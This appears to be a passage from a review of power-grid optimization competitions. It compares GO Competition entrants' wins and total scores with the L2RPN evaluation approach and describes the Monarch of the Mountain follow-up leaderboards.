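| Program | Best plan found (667 problems) | Total score ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| YongOptimization | 331 | 1,103.1 |
| GravityX | 105 | 812.9 |
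| TIM-GO | 89 | 1,119.1 |
| The Blackouts | 56 | 590.6 |
| GOT-BSI-OPF | 47 | 1,120.3 |
| Organizers' benchmark | 0 | 1,091.4 |

The Blackouts found the best plan for more problems than GOT-BSI-OPF did, but its total score was only about half as high. A run without a valid plan scored 0, so The Blackouts probably failed to find one for many problems. The organizers' benchmark never found the best plan, yet its total was within 3% of what the best plans for all the problems would have earned. An operator who needs a usable plan every day would choose the benchmark over The Blackouts.

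Counting wins is useful because it rewards unusual methods that are excellent on some problems and poor on others. But it gives the same credit for winning by one dollar as by a million, and treats a close second the same as returning nothing. The L2RPN average is better in this respect because every week affects the result, including those an agent fails.

The GO programs also face less uncertainty. They are given the demand and the available wind and solar power for the whole period, along with a list of outages to prepare for. The formula adds up overloads after an outage but does not model the cascade they might cause. An L2RPN agent has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions and react to events it could not foresee, which is much of what control room operators do in real time. Marchesini and colleagues therefore describe the GO Competition as better suited to planning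 ahead than to making decisions step by step.

After the second challenge, a follow-up contest called Monarch of the Mountain dropped the time limit and the common hardware. ARPA-E (2021) gave each scenario its own leaderboard and listed a new plan only if it beat the best one so far. Entrants submitted plans instead of programs, so the results don't show how a program would do on an unfamiliar problem. But each leaderboard shows a result that somebody has achieved, and L2RPN has had no comparable reference since the 2019 oracle.
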